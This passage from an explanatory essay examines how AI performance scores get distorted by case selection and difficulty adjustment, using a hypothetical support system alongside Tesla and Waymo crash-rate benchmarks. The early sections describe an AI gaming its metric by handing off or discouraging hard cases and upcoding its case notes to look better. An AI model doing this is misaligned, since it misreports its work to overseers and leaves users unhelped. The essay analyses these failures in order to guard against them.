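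| True fallback success | Credit the developer gives | What the system learns | Score it earns | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | Keep the hard cases | 70 | 70 |
| 30% | 0.50 | Hand them over | 74 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.60 | Hand them over | 78 | 78 |
| 60% | 0.35 | Keep them | 70 | 70 |

In the second row, the developer sees the score rise from 70 to 74 while the number of people helped falls to 66. In the last row, the system keeps cases that the staff would have handled better, so it solves 70 when 78 could have been solved. A random sample like the one described above gives good estimates, because past handovers may be unusually easy or hard.

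A system could also discourage users before they explain what they want, so that difficult requests are never counted as cases. To prevent this, the developer has to count each case from the user's first message and follow what happens to people who leave. Reporting results by difficulty would also help. A vendor whose system attempted only easy cases would then have to report, for example, 0 attempts out of 40 hard cases alongside its 90% success rate.

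### Keeping the risk model's inputs out of the system's hands

If the developer adjusts the score for difficulty, an AI that writes the case notes may be able to change its own number of expected failures. For the support system, that number is 6 of the 60 easy cases and 24 of the 40 hard ones, or 30 in all. If its notes make 20 easy cases look hard, expected failures rise to 40. With 30 actual failures, its ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E) drops from 1.0 to 0.75, though its work has not improved. If notes that mention more complications tend to receive a higher reward, training will make such notes more common.

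A developer can prevent upcoding by fixing the risk model's inputs before the system does anything, for example by using only the customer's first message and account history. A separate model, trained without the same reward, could rate the difficulty. But early information is incomplete. A customer may begin by asking about a wrong charge, and the system may learn ten minutes later that someone has stolen the account. If the risk model can't use that information, the case carries hidden risk, and the system gains by dropping it after discovering the theft. The developer therefore has to either accept some hidden risk to prevent upcoding or check later additions to the record independently.

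In Massachusetts, experts review the medical registry entries that raise predicted risk most. Shahian and colleagues recommend comparing the cases that hospitals submit with their operating-room logs, so that a hospital can't leave out patients who died. A developer could similarly compare the scored cases with the server's own log of requests, which would have exposed Composer's discarded failures.

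### Correcting Tesla's crash rates for easy roads

Driving shows how much an AI system's record can change after adjustment for easy conditions. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The driver chooses the system's cases by deciding when to turn it on. In its safety reports from 2018 to 2021, Tesla compared its cars using Autopilot with its cars driven by people with the help of safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reported crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot.

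Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of Autopilot's lower crash rate this explained. In a study he used, drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of their other miles. In a large national study, ordinary drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

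For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If *r* is the rate on freeways, then:

0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, so r ≈ 22.3

People in the national study drove 28% of their miles on freeways and 72% elsewhere. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would have been:

0.28r + 0.72 × 2.01r ≈ 38.6

The same calculation raises the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all 11 quarters, the advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

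These are rough estimates. Goodall had to assume that the national ratio of 2.01 also applied to Teslas, and his figures for where people used Autopilot came from 25 Teslas, many of them driven around Boston. The adjustment also doesn't account for drivers turning Autopilot on and off on the same road. They often turn it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely, so even the remaining 10% may be partly due to easier driving.

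### Tesla's newer figures

Tesla later claimed that its cars using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that also handles city streets under supervision, were ten times safer than the average driver. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted only its crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. When a former government statistician compared airbag crashes with airbag crashes, the factor fell to about three. Even that doesn't show that the software makes driving three times safer, because Teslas are much newer than the average American car and have better safety features.

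Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) should be compared with people driving the same cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he uses Tesla's November 2025 figures to calculate that cars using FSD go about 1.8 times as far between major crashes, 8.9 million miles against 5 million. He doubts even this figure, partly because people probably use FSD on easier miles. For instance, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

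Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas American regulators require companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after such a system turns off. A short window has the same weakness as a hospital score that ignores deaths soon after discharge, because handing control to the driver or discharging the patient shortly before a failure can shift that failure to someone else's record.

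Tesla has since published results by type of road. *Article 39*, a web page supporting its application for approval in Europe, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Separating the results by road type removes the simplest form of the freeway problem. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could affect the results.

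Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, so drivers couldn't choose only easy stretches. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of how the car handled features such as junctions and crossings. This is a useful check, but Tesla chose the routes, and the tests didn't compare FSD with human drivers on them.

Tesla also supplies part of the benchmark. National data don't divide crashes into highway and non-highway driving the way Tesla does, so the company splits the American average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. It argues that a fleet of over three million vehicles is representative enough. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without Tesla's data, and anything unusual about where its customers drive would affect the benchmark.

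### Matching Waymo's benchmark to place and time

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so nobody in the car can take over before a difficult junction. The company still decides where and when they operate. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, who work for Waymo, calculated how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as its taxis. They divided each area into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the number of miles Waymo drove there:

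Benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

In an invented example, people crash 4 times per million miles in quiet districts and 10 times in busy ones. They do 80% of their driving in quiet districts, so their average is 5.2. A taxi fleet does only 40% of its driving there, and people with that mix of driving would average 7.6. If the fleet crashes 5 times per million miles, its rate is 4% lower than people's actual average and 34% lower than the average adjusted for where the fleet drives.

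The adjustment can also make a company's record look worse. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the matched benchmark was below the city average. It rose above the average as Waymo expanded into busier areas. By June 2024, matching by place had raised the human benchmark for crashes reported to the police from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles in San Francisco, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in the Phoenix area.

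Those benchmarks covered only surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) added separate rates for freeways, so that safer freeway miles would not make the company's record look better as its service expanded. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the fatal crash rate in the 50 largest American urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways.

The latest version of the benchmark also matches by day and hour. People do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are two to six times the average. Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving in those hours. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that people who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's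 rate of crashes with any injury was 82% below this matched benchmark. It would have been about 69% to 75% below the unmatched average.

| Comparison | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot, against Teslas without it | 43% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Distance between crashes in Teslas using driver assistance, against the US average | 10 times as far | About 3 times as far |
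| Human crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 5.86 | 8.08 |
| Waymo crashes with any injury, against human drivers | About 69–75% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo benefits from these adjustments and its own employees made them, which is a reason for caution, though it publishes the method and relies heavily on public crash records. A larger problem is that a high crash rate at 2 a.m. reflects drunk or exhausted drivers as well as difficult conditions, so matching by time gives Waymo credit for being better than those drivers. That makes sense if its taxis replace those drivers, but the matched benchmark is too easy if the taxis replace sober taxi drivers.

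The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, provides an outside check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report many minor crashes that a person would never report to the police, so the researchers judged which ones were comparable. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on little driving.

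IIHS could not do the same for other companies, because they don't publish how many miles their vehicles drive without a human driver. To compare the companies, a regulator would need to require those figures, broken down by place and time.

Even Waymo's matched benchmark doesn't account for the trips its cars don't make. Chen and colleagues report that the taxis don't operate in heavy fog, heavy rain or blowing sand beyond certain limits, and that the benchmark isn't adjusted for weather. Such conditions are fairly rare in the cities they studied, but will matter more as the service spreads. Stopping in thick fog may well be the safest choice for the taxi, but its would-be passenger may then drive instead, and if he crashes, the crash counts in the human record.
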